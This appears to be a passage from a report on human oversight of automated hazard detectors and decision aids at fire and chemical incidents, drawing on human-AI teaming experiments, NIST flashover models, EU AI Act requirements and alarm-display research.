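In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work people do with machines into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An ordinary fire sprinkler automates all four with a glass bulb that breaks in the heat. ROCSAFE's drones gathered information, its threat model analysed it, and its ranked list of procedures partly automated the choice of action.

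Automating the early stages of a decision can settle the outcome even if a person formally makes the choice. Suppose a chemical is leaking somewhere in a yard with 40 storage bays. A drone measures 30 of them and skips ten that lie under a roof. The software shows only readings above its alarm threshold. All three are on the north side, so it recommends evacuating the houses to the north. The commander can refuse, but the flight plan, the threshold and the recommendation leave her no apparent reason to. Her screen doesn't show that the drone skipped ten bays, or that four readings on the south side fell just short of the threshold.

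### Approval, veto and review

The ways of overseeing a system's actions differ mainly in what happens if the person does nothing. A system that needs approval before it acts will wait. When the Austrian robot UGV-CBRN took samples, for example, its arm moved only when the operator triggered each movement. A system supervised by someone with a veto carries on, as the robots in Dstl's shopping-unit trial did unless an operator switched to remote control. A person who reviews an action afterwards can only repair any damage or change the settings for next time.

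At an incident the person often does nothing, perhaps because they are on the radio. Let *r* be the probability that an action is right when the system proposes it, and *u* the share of proposals that the person misses. If the system waits for approval, a missed proposal delays a right action, at an expected cost of *u* × *r* × C(delay). If the system goes ahead unless the person vetoes it, a missed proposal lets a wrong action through, at an expected cost of *u* × (1 − *r*) × C(wrong action). The veto is therefore the better arrangement when

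*r* × C(delay) > (1 − *r*) × C(wrong action)

The share *u* of proposals that the person misses drops out of the comparison, so it affects how much better one arrangement is than the other but not which one is better.

If the action responds to an alarm, *r* is the alarm's positive predictive value, which was 4.5 per cent for the invented sensor at the station. Automatic evacuation with a veto would make sense there only if a delay did about 21 times as much harm as a needless evacuation. The formula assumes that people are equally attentive whether they have to approve an action or can veto it. In practice, a request for approval interrupts them, while their attention can wander if the system carries on by itself. This is another reason to prefer approval when a wrong action would do serious harm.

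### What an overseer needs

Human oversight is a person's real ability to understand, question, override or stop what a system reports or does. It requires information, competence, time and authority, and lacking any one of them can make the other three useless. The commander in the storage yard had the authority to refuse and may have had enough time, but she lacked the information. An expert with a perfect display but only three seconds to read it is no better off, and neither is a junior officer who has to telephone headquarters before overriding a machine.

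Competence is the hardest of the four to supply at short notice. In *AI can support the fire service — but only if safety leads*, Johnson and Marshall advise fire chiefs to decide when AI may assist and when human judgement must lead. They warn that younger firefighters are often the most comfortable with new software and the least able to recognise an answer that is outdated or too simple. Both have decades of fire-service experience, but they work for the safety company UL Solutions and use the article to promote UL 3115, the company's scheme for evaluating AI products. They write mainly about language models that answer questions on codes and training. Their point about experience also applies to detectors, because a commander who has seen many nuisance alarms from granite is more likely to suspect that a new alarm has the same cause.

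It is much easier for a regulator to check that a stop button exists than to check whether anyone would press it at the right moment. Traditional compliance testing cannot easily show whether oversight is effective, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). A fire service could learn more by running drills in which the system is sometimes wrong and counting how often the overseer catches the error in time.

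### The argument for a human decision

The usual argument for leaving the decision to a person has three premises. People at the scene know things the sensors cannot measure. Deciding on entry, evacuation or rescue means weighing lives against time and property, which is a value judgement. Somebody has to be accountable for the result. Each premise is plausible, but each supports a slightly different role for the person.

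#### Whether people add what the sensors lack

If people contribute useful knowledge, a person and a machine together should do better than either alone. The evidence on this comes from other fields, not from hazardous scenes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone.

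The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at classifying birds in pictures and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81 per cent on the birds alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. On the hotel reviews they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with help, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

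A commander's veto is probably more useful on some questions than on others. An experienced officer may well judge the stability of a damaged wagon better than software does. But nobody can judge the concentration of an odourless gas by looking, so an officer who overrides a working gas detector on instinct is likely to make the assessment less accurate.

Newer evidence does not show the shortfall shrinking, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction in its studies from 2022–23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People and AI together again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, they again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers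 checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step, and they excluded simple classifiers, which many scene detectors use.

Both analyses provide weak evidence that dividing the work between people and AI helps. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that gave them separate parts of a task, too few to support a firm conclusion. The 2026 analysis included more, and dividing the work was associated with better results, although the experiments also differed in other ways. At a hazardous scene, this would mean using the instrument to measure the gas and leaving the officer to assess the wagon, instead of having both assess everything.

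More informative confidence scores may also help. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with several AIs that were each correct 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence tracked their correctness. The measure runs from 0.5, where confidence is no guide to correctness, to 1, where the AI is always more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A rise of 0.1 went with a gain of about 2 percentage points over the better partner, human or AI. The 2024 analysis found that showing confidence made no significant difference on average, perhaps because many of the systems' confidence scores were not very informative.

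These experiments only partly test the premise, though, because in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each judged the whole case, often from the same picture or text. A commander may know something that no sensor has measured. Suppose the invented sensor sounds at the station and a ticket clerk tells the commander that three passengers have collapsed. If such a report is 20 times as likely with the hazard as without it, the probability of the hazard rises from 4.5 per cent to about 49 per cent, far above the 17 per cent threshold for evacuation.

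But the commander's contribution is a fact that she could give to the system, as ROCSAFE's commander could. The premise therefore supports involving people in gathering and analysing information more than it supports giving them the final decision. Giving them the final decision matters when there is no time to enter the fact or the software has no way to accept it. The second problem is less common now that language models can take in spoken remarks, but somebody still has to notice that a remark is worth making.

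#### Who sets the priorities

A sensor reading cannot determine how long a delay is worth accepting to avoid an injury. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes University of Michigan experiments on what happens when a machine's priorities differ from a person's. Students guided a soldier through 40 buildings in a simulated town where gunmen might be hiding. At each building, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and an agent advised whether to send in an armoured robot first. Deploying the robot took about 15 seconds, but going in without it when a gunman was there reduced the soldier's health by 5 points.

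In a companion work, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) report that participants had 25 minutes and that 23 of the 40 buildings held a threat. Sending the robot every time would have used ten of those minutes. The situation resembles a commander's decision about whether to enter, but the participants were students at a keyboard, not responders, and they faced gunmen instead of a chemical hazard.

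The agent gives a weight *w* to health and 1 − *w* to time. In the companion work's computer simulation, an injury and a deployment each cost 10 units before weighting. With a threat probability of *p*, sending the robot costs 10(1 − *w*), and not sending it has an expected cost of 10*wp*. If the agent looks only at the building in front of it, it should send the robot when

*p* > (1 − *w*) / *w*

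With a weight of 0.75 on health, the threshold for sending the robot is 33 per cent, and with a weight of 0.6 it is 67 per cent. If the drone reports a 50 per cent chance of a threat, only a person with the higher weight should send the robot. Both people are right by their own priorities, and a more accurate drone would not resolve their disagreement.

The researchers compared three agents. One had fixed priorities and assumed that the participant shared them. Another estimated the participant's priorities from their choices, but only to predict what they would do. The third, the matching agent, also estimated the participant's priorities but adopted them as its own. Every participant worked with all three. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the agents started with a good estimate of people's priorities, based on earlier participants. In the second, with 24 students, the agents started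 with no such information.

| | Fixed priorities | Estimated, not adopted | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting estimate: advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Good starting estimate: average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good starting estimate: performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| No starting estimate: advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| No starting estimate: average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
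| No starting estimate: performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Performance did not differ significantly between the agents in either experiment. It was measured by the health and time left at the end, weighted by the priorities each participant had stated beforehand. Matching raised trust and agreement, and lowered reported workload, only when the agents had no good starting estimate. With a good estimate, there was little left to match, and participants were less willing to rely on the matching agent than on the fixed one. Bhat and Shi suggest that the matching agent's small adjustments made it less predictable.

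Bhat and colleagues think performance stayed level because participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves. If so, participants agreed with the matching agent more often because it had learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. A fire service that judged a system by how often commanders took its advice would count the rise from 28 to 36 as a success, although nobody had done measurably better. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a real gain of a few points.

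In the companion simulation, a mismatch damaged trust mainly when threats were common. Matching had a drawback when threats were rare. Extremely cautious simulated people lost trust in an equally cautious agent, because its advice looked like a waste of time in one empty building after another.

In a real incident, it also matters whose priorities the agent matches. A commander risks other people's lives and property, and if the software learned each commander's preferences, the size of a cordon would depend on who was on shift. It seems better for the service to set and publish the weights in advance, and to let the commander depart from them for a stated reason. People would still make the value judgement, but they would make most of it before the incident. However, weights set in advance cannot cover everything. In Denver, officials weighed a tularemia alarm against the risk of panic at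 a political convention, a risk that few engineers would have included in a formula.

#### Who answers for the result

Critics of human oversight object that a nominal overseer may serve only to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, an officer might supervise six robots and have ten seconds to veto each area the robots mark as clean, without seeing the readings. If someone then walked through contamination in one of those areas, the inquiry would find the officer's name on the decision. Punishing the officer would not improve the next decision, and it would draw attention away from the manufacturer and the managers who assigned six robots to one person.

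This objection is right about nominal oversight, but responsibility should still go to whoever could have changed the outcome. Nobody approves a sprinkler opening, yet its installer, its inspector and the building's owner can all be held to account. An officer can fairly be held responsible for whether they used a veto if they had the information, competence, time and authority to use it. To establish this afterwards, the service needs a record of what was on the screen, how long it was there and whether the override worked.

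The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output over contrary information. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the law divides responsibility unevenly and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the case of the six robots, a warning in the manufacturer's manual would not give the officer more than ten seconds.

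### Flashover, when only seconds remain

In a flashover, nearly everything that can burn in a room ignites almost at once, typically at about 600 °C. It is a hard case for human decision-making because it can kill a firefighter before a commander outside has read a message. In April 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Smart Firefighting*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, stated that firefighters rely solely on their experience to recognise flashover.

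Software could use a building's heat detectors to predict flashover, but most detectors fail above about 150 °C. NIST's P-Flash, a machine-learning model, predicts flashover from the readings taken before detectors fail and from the detectors that still work. Its developers simulated 5,041 fires in a one-storey, three-bedroom house, trained the model on 4,033 and kept 504 for the final test. NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger* reports that the model correctly predicted flashover one minute ahead in about 86 per cent of the simulated fires. Most of its errors were predictions that came too early, which are safer than late ones.

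The team then tested whether P-Flash could predict flashover up to 30 seconds ahead, using data from 13 real fires in a house of the same design. It did well when the fire started in an open area such as the kitchen or living room, but it almost never predicted flashover when the fire started in a bedroom with the door closed. Temperatures in the real fires rose nearly twice as fast as in the simulations, probably because a small closed room traps heat. A firefighter searching bedrooms for sleeping people would rarely have been warned in some of the most dangerous rooms.

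P-Flash's successor, FlashNet, covers 17 kinds of home instead of one. The researchers simulated more than 41,000 fires, and the model predicted flashover 30 seconds ahead with at best 92.1 per cent accuracy. It also missed fewer flashovers than the five other tools tested, according to NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters*. These results come only from simulations, however, and P-Flash had also performed well until it was tested on real bedroom fires. The team said in 2022 that it would have to build and burn real structures before anyone could use FlashNet at a fire.

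If a reliable version existed and gave 30 seconds' warning, a commander who received the message first might take 15 of those seconds to read it and radio the crew. Under the rule for choosing between approval and a veto, the software should therefore warn the crew directly. This holds even if most warnings are wrong, because a few seconds of distraction is less harmful than a death that an earlier warning could have prevented.

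Whether to leave the room is a different decision. For a crew in an empty room, staying through a flashover might be 100 times as bad as leaving for nothing, so they should leave if the probability of a flashover is above about 1 per cent. If they can see a child, the child could die if they leave for nothing. Staying through a flashover might then be only twice as bad as leaving for nothing, which raises the threshold to 33 per cent. The software has no information about the child and nobody has time to enter it, so in this case the argument from context does support letting people make the final decision.

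Crews can't work through probabilities in 15 seconds, so the service has to decide most of the response beforehand. For example, it could train crews to leave on a warning unless they can see a casualty. It should be much more cautious about letting the software close doors or change the ventilation by itself, because a wrong move could trap someone or feed the fire. Crews must also keep watching for the signs themselves, because the lack of a warning from a model that fails in closed bedrooms is no evidence that a bedroom is safe.

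### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU has written some of these conditions into law. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. These duties cover the information overseers need and the technical means to exercise their authority. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not specify how much time an overseer must have, but it requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

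The EU AI Act's high-risk obligations do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that this law has been in force since July 2026. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

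Annex III does not name hazard detectors. Its closest entry covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for them, and systems for emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include several examples close to scene detection.

| Example in the draft | Treatment |
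|---|---|
| Commander's display that combines data from responders, robots, drones and radioactivity or toxin sensors | On the list, but exempt if it only arranges facts |
| Wildfire system that triggers dispatch or clearly recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
| Wildfire or flood risk tool whose output analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm | On the list, but exempt as preparation |
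| General disaster forecasting with no link to dispatch | Not on the list |
| Patrol robot in a heating plant that can only detect | Not on the list |
| Fire-alarm control in a critical operator's cloud computing centre | High-risk |

On this reading, a robot that only reports gas concentrations would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, while software that recommends where to send crews would fall under them. A ROCSAFE-style threat estimate lies between the two, because it interprets the evidence without dispatching anyone. A detector could also count as high-risk under Annex I if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The draft guidelines are not entirely consistent about detection. They exclude the patrol robot because it cannot intervene, but elsewhere they count monitoring for dangerous situations as a safety function. They are also not binding, and had not been finalised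 when Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) described them.

Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a human to the process, and linked components count as one system if together they influence a decision. The exemption for displays that only arrange facts is harder to apply. Without its recommendation, the screen in the storage yard would still have shown three accurate readings, and the commander would still have looked north. The draft does not settle whether choosing which facts to show counts as merely arranging them. A fire service can write the requirements of Article 14, and a minimum time for decisions, into its purchase contracts now, without waiting for that question to be answered.

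## How alerts are presented to responders

Even a display that only arranges facts must show them in some form, such as a light, a number or a patch of colour on a map, and that form limits what a commander can work out. Suppose a robot drives into the loading bay of a goods depot and its vapour sensor reads 6 parts per million (ppm) of a toxic gas, just above an alarm threshold of 5 ppm. The table shows this invented detection in six forms.

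| Form | On the screen | What the commander can infer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state alarm | Red light: toxic gas | The reading is above the threshold | How far above, and whether it is rising |
| Graded alarm | Amber light: toxic gas possible | The evidence is weaker than for a red light | How often amber turns out to be real |
| Numerical confidence | Toxic gas, 70% | The software rates this above a detection at 50% | Whether gas is present in 70 of 100 such cases |
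| Raw reading | 6 ppm, up from 2 ppm three minutes ago | The level is near the threshold and rising | Whether a harmless vapour could cause the same reading |
| Stated reasons | One vapour sensor positive, a second negative, no leak on camera | The evidence conflicts, so an instrument may be faulty | Which instrument to believe |
| Hazard map | Red patch at the east door, green elsewhere | The west door looks like the better way in | Which green areas the robot actually measured |

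A two-state alarm is quick to read and needs little training, but it applies one threshold to every decision. A graded alarm could use a different colour for each decision. In the earlier examples, it could turn amber at 2 per cent, the threshold for protective suits, and red at 17 per cent, the threshold for an evacuation.

A raw reading requires the most interpretation from the commander, who has to know what level is dangerous and what else the sensor responds to, and someone has to keep checking it. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, describes a similar trade-off in which nurses who reviewed trends without alarms were interrupted less but relied on scheduled reviews to spot problems. Responders at an incident have no such schedule, so a raw reading is more useful alongside an alarm than in place of one.

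### Why 70 per cent confidence may not mean a 70 per cent chance

A confidence score equals the probability of a hazard only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, the hazard is present in about 70 of every 100 detections scored at 70 per cent. Many scores measure something else. A chemical instrument's score may show how closely a reading matches a pattern in its library. A neural network that classifies substances usually gives scores that add up to 100 per cent across the categories on its list, so it can give one category a high score even if the real substance is not on the list.

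Checking calibration takes a lot of data. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* tested a model that uses motion sensors to recognise when someone is getting out of bed. Over 7,978 short stretches of data, the average score was 2.01 per cent, very close to the true rate of 2.12 per cent. But nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 100 per cent, so there was little evidence about what a score in the middle meant. With the alarm threshold at 20 per cent, the model caught 94.1 per cent of bed exits and gave 4.0 false alarms an hour. At 70 per cent, it caught 87.0 per cent and gave 0.7 false alarms an hour. Few developers of hazard detectors could calculate detection and false-alarm rates at each threshold from real incidents.

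Even a well-calibrated score can mislead in a new setting. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on test runs in which the hazard is present half the time. A score of 70 per cent then means odds of 7 to 3. Since the starting odds were even, the evidence is 7/3 times as likely with the hazard as without it. At a scene with casualties, where the commander's starting estimate is 30 per cent, the odds become 3/7 × 7/3 = 1, so the probability is 50 per cent. At the station, where the hazard is present in 1 in 1,000 checks, the same score means a probability of about 0.2 per cent. The software could correct for this if someone entered the starting estimate. Otherwise, the screen will show 70 per cent in both places, and a graded alarm will show the same colour.

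The choice of accuracy figure shown to responders also matters. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had about 60 university students keep a simulated swarm of drones on course while an imperfect detector checked the drones' images for threats. Some students learned how often the detector's alarms and silences were correct, some learned its overall accuracy, and others learned its hit rate (sensitivity) and how often it stayed silent when there was no threat. The last group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower, probably because they had to combine those rates in their heads with the base rate, or how common threats were. Sensitivity is a poor figure to show on the screen, though it may be the easiest for a manufacturer to supply.

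### Graded alarms against two-state alarms

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that showed how likely a signal was. Participants did a tracking task and, as a second task, judged whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or from noise. The researchers concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload, but the study had only four participants and so provides limited evidence.

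*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) reports an experiment with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did sums to order chemicals and decided whether to repair containers that an alarm system had flagged as faulty. One version of the system gave only red alarms, 43 per cent of which were correct. The other flagged just as many containers but divided them into red alarms, 88 per cent correct, and yellow warnings, 29 per cent correct. When participants could not check the containers themselves, they acted on about 70 per cent of the alarms from the red-only system. With the red and yellow system, they acted on 99 per cent of the red alarms and 31 per cent of the yellow warnings.

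In another version, participants could look at the raw data before deciding. Those with the two-state system checked 92 per cent of its alarms, while those with the graded system checked 92 per cent of the warnings but only 37 per cent of the red alarms. Checking removed the difference in errors between the systems, but people with the graded system got more of their other work done. That is probably the more relevant result for a commander, who can usually ask for a second reading but has many other things to do. However, the check in the experiment was quick and always correct, unlike most checks at a hazardous scene.

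In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk added a system with four states. The 44 students practised with feedback, then learned how often each kind of alert was correct. In the main test, the systems flagged 68 of 100 containers, of which about 29 were actually faulty. The number of alerts the students acted on was measured. The other two rows in the table are calculated from it, assuming that students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour because they had no other information to judge by.

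| | Two states | Three states | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts acted on, out of 68 | 38 | 28 | 29 |
| Faulty containers repaired, out of 29 (calculated) | 16.2 | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| Good containers repaired needlessly (calculated) | 21.8 | 10.5 | 8.8 |

In the experiment, both graded systems significantly reduced needless repairs, but neither significantly reduced the number of missed faults. With the four-state system, students acted on all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and only one of the 34 yellow warnings, although about six of the yellow warnings were real.

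Ignoring the yellow warnings was sensible in the experiment. Students lost two points for either kind of mistake, so a repair was worthwhile only if a fault was more likely than not. Ignoring them at a hazardous scene would be dangerous, because even the weakest warning was correct 18 per cent of the time, far above the 2 per cent threshold for wearing a suit. A fire service that adopts graded alarms therefore has to teach crews what to do at each colour, or they may respond to yellow as they would to green.

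Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that students had treated the four states as two, with a stricter threshold between them. A later experiment with 60 students at the Technical University of Berlin compared the graded systems with a two-state alarm that had such a threshold. People using the stricter alarm missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more, because they acted on it more consistently. The result is a reason not to add colours by default. But 30 per cent of the containers in the task were faulty. Where hazards are much rarer, most alarms may still be false even with a stricter threshold.

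Aviation provides some contrary evidence. In four experiments on an alarm for cockpit traffic displays, Colcombe found that alarms with a low threshold harmed performance on other tasks and that grading the alerts did not offset this harm. The published work, Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, used student pilots. Grading lets people ignore a weak alert sooner, but each alert can still interrupt them.

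### A scout robot and three kinds of message

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes the experiment that most resembles a decision to enter a contaminated building. Participants searched a simulated town with a scout robot that had a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that could detect gunmen and a microphone that could pick up conversations. Each of the three missions had eight buildings to search. The robot scanned each building and reported that it was safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and about 30 seconds to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to restart its search of the town.

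Wang and colleagues made six versions of the robot. Three were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe, and 16.7 per cent of their recommendations were wrong. At each level of ability, one robot gave only its verdict, another added a confidence figure, such as 78 per cent, and a third added what each sensor had found. The researchers used the robot's calculated probability as its confidence figure, but noted that probability and confidence are generally different.

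The study had 160 participants, all online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the analysis covered 140 of them. Each participant worked with only one version of the robot. Three participants had training in reconnaissance or in search and rescue.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence | Verdict and sensor findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty camera: trust, 1 to 7 | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
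| Faulty camera: advice followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Faulty camera: correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Faulty camera: missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Always right: trust, 1 to 7 | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Always right: advice followed | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Always right: correct decisions | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Always right: missions completed | 77.4% | 94.7% | 91.7% |

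Both kinds of explanation significantly increased trust, correct decisions and completed missions when the robot was faulty, but they did not significantly change how often people followed its advice. When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any measure in the table.

Someone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. People who saw only its verdict did worse than that, so their own judgement was costing them points. The averages show roughly where. Correct decisions consist of right advice followed and wrong advice rejected, and all advice followed consists of right advice followed and wrong advice followed. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves the wrong advice rejected minus the wrong advice followed. These two together make up *e*, the share of advice that is wrong, so

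wrong advice rejected = (correct decisions − advice followed + *e*) / 2

With *e* at 16.7 per cent, people who saw only the verdict rejected about 43 per cent of the robot's wrong advice and 22 per cent of its right advice. With a confidence figure, the rates were about 72 and 4 per cent, and with the sensor findings, about 66 and 9 per cent. These are estimates, since restarted missions may have changed the mix of buildings. They suggest that explanations helped people catch more errors, but helped even more by making them less likely to reject good advice.

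#### Why naming the sensors can reveal a faulty camera

If the robot labels a café safe when gunmen are inside, and reports nothing else, the participant knows that something is wrong with the robot but not whether the fault is in the camera, the microphone or the software that combines their data. If the robot also reports that the camera detected no gunmen, the participant can attribute the error to the camera and still trust the chemical sensor.

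Repeated misses quickly become strong evidence that a camera is broken. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the camera is broken, a working camera misses one gunman in ten, and a broken one misses them all. Each miss multiplies the odds that the camera is broken by ten, so the probability rises to about 34 per cent after one miss and 84 per cent after two.

A second sensor can expose the error before anyone goes in. If the camera shows no gunmen but the microphone picks up a hostile conversation, the participant has a reason to put on the gear despite the robot's verdict. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) describe another version of the robot in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, which gave the findings of the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone. With the faulty camera, people who saw these two findings made the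 correct decision 74.0 per cent of the time and completed 43.0 per cent of missions, no better than people who saw only the verdict. They could learn that the camera was unreliable, but they could not tell which of its "no gunmen" reports were wrong.

That comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran the two-sensor version in an earlier round, and its messages also included advice about the gear, which they later dropped. The two papers also share most of their data, so the second does not independently confirm the first. It is still plausible that a display should include a finding that can contradict the doubtful one. At a chemical scene, though, two working sensors can disagree, since a camera may show no leak even when a colourless gas is escaping.

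#### What happened when the robot promised to learn

Wang, Pynadath and colleagues later tested 61 students at a US military college in *Is It My looks?*. Each student worked through eight missions of 15 buildings, with a different robot for each mission. All the robots were right 80 per cent of the time, and half of the robots looked like dogs. Some gave a confidence figure. Some admitted each error afterwards and promised to update their algorithms after the mission, but never explained what they had learned.

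| | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 7 | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Correctly named the faulty parts | 41.4% | 27.5% |

In this study, showing a confidence figure made people follow the robot less often, and they were right more often as a result. By the same formula, students who saw only the robot's verdict caught almost none of its wrong advice, while those who also saw a confidence figure caught about two thirds.

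Students who saw the confidence figure were worse at naming the parts that needed repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that these students relied on the number without thinking about where it came from, while the others had to work out what was wrong with the robot. This is a problem for a crew that will use the same robot the next day. Showing the number together with the sensor findings might avoid this problem, but none of these experiments tested the combination.

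The promise to learn had no significant effect overall. It raised trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13, when the robot gave no confidence figure, but that result was only marginally significant. Each robot worked for one mission, so students never saw whether it kept its promise. Students initially trusted the dog-like robots less than the mechanical ones, 3.58 against 4.39, but the difference disappeared after the first mission.

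All these participants found out whether the robot had been right as soon as they entered a building. A firefighter who walks through an invisible contaminant may find out hours later, or never, and so has much less chance to learn which messages to believe. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, also found that trust was more closely related to how often people made correct decisions than to how often they obeyed the robot. Responders who rarely learn the outcome often would not know whether their decisions were correct, so they could not rely on that to judge the robot either.

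### Newer evidence from pharmacies and image analysis

Some displays show how certain a confidence figure is. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), 30 licensed pharmacists checked whether pictures of filled medicine bottles matched the prescription. An AI system that was right 82 per cent of the time recommended accepting or rejecting each bottle. Half of the pharmacists also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities, which the model had produced by analysing the same picture 50 times with random parts of its network switched off. A narrow cluster of probabilities meant that the analyses agreed.

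Pharmacists who saw the histogram ended with more trust in the system. Their trust also rose more when the system approved a correct bottle and fell more when it approved a wrong one, as trust should. But their trust fell when the system correctly rejected a wrong bottle, which is harder to justify. In the experiment, the system wrongly approved only two bottles in 100, and the reported results cover trust, not whether pharmacists made fewer mistakes. An incident commander would also have less time than a pharmacist to study a histogram.

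Another way to keep people from simply accepting the output is to ask for their own judgement at an intermediate step. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (Humr and Canan, 2024) tested a version of this with 192 online workers and military graduate students. Participants saw pictures in which a simulated AI had labelled and counted objects. Some had to agree or disagree with the result, while others only acknowledged it. Everyone then rated how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI in future.

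People who had to agree or disagree were more willing to delegate to the AI, although it was right only 48 per cent of the time. Participants did not know this figure and believed that several systems had produced the labels, so they were not more willing because they had found the AI to be accurate. The experiment measured willingness to delegate, not accuracy, but it gives reason not to assume that an "agree" button makes people more critical. It did not test asking commanders for an estimate before they see the system's output.

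### Gloves, masks, noise and the radio

The people in these experiments worked at computers, without thick gloves or fogged visors. It is unknown how well the results carry over to crews in protective suits, so the design advice here is inferred from the conditions those crews work in.

A responder wearing gloves can press one large button but may not be able to open a menu. If the reasons for an alarm are on a second screen, the crew effectively knows only whether the alarm is on or off. A visor, bright sun or colour blindness can make amber and red hard to tell apart, so a graded alarm should also use different words or shapes for each level. In a noisy place, vibration may be easier to notice than a tone, though a responder can distinguish only a few vibration patterns through a suit.

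On a small screen, more detail means smaller text. A crew member's screen should probably show the action and the place, such as "Masks on, east door", with one line for the main reason. The commander or an assistant outside can use a larger screen with the readings, the sensor findings and the map. This arrangement suits the Graz robot, which one firefighter steers while another reads the values. The person with the detail then has to pass it on, usually by radio.

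Information can easily lose its qualifications as people relay it. Wang and colleagues cite a review of research on risk communication which found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but use words to pass them on. Suppose the tablet at the depot shows an amber warning, 6 ppm at the east door, no leak on camera and no measurement beyond the first row of pallets. The operator radios "possible gas at the east door". The sector officer reports "gas at the east side", and the note on the command board reads "gas in loading bay". The note omits that one sensor was barely over its threshold and that most of the bay is unmeasured. If each person drops the word "possible" one time in five, it remains after three relays only about half the time.

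The error can also go the other way, with "nothing confirmed" reaching the crew as "nothing there", which is more dangerous. Reading a message back catches words the listener misheard, but not details the speaker left out. A short fixed format would help more, giving the substance, reading, place, time, instrument and what nobody has checked yet. The commander should also separate the order from the finding, as in "Masks on. Gas not confirmed." The crew can then act at once without treating the hazard as established, and whoever writes the log can record both.

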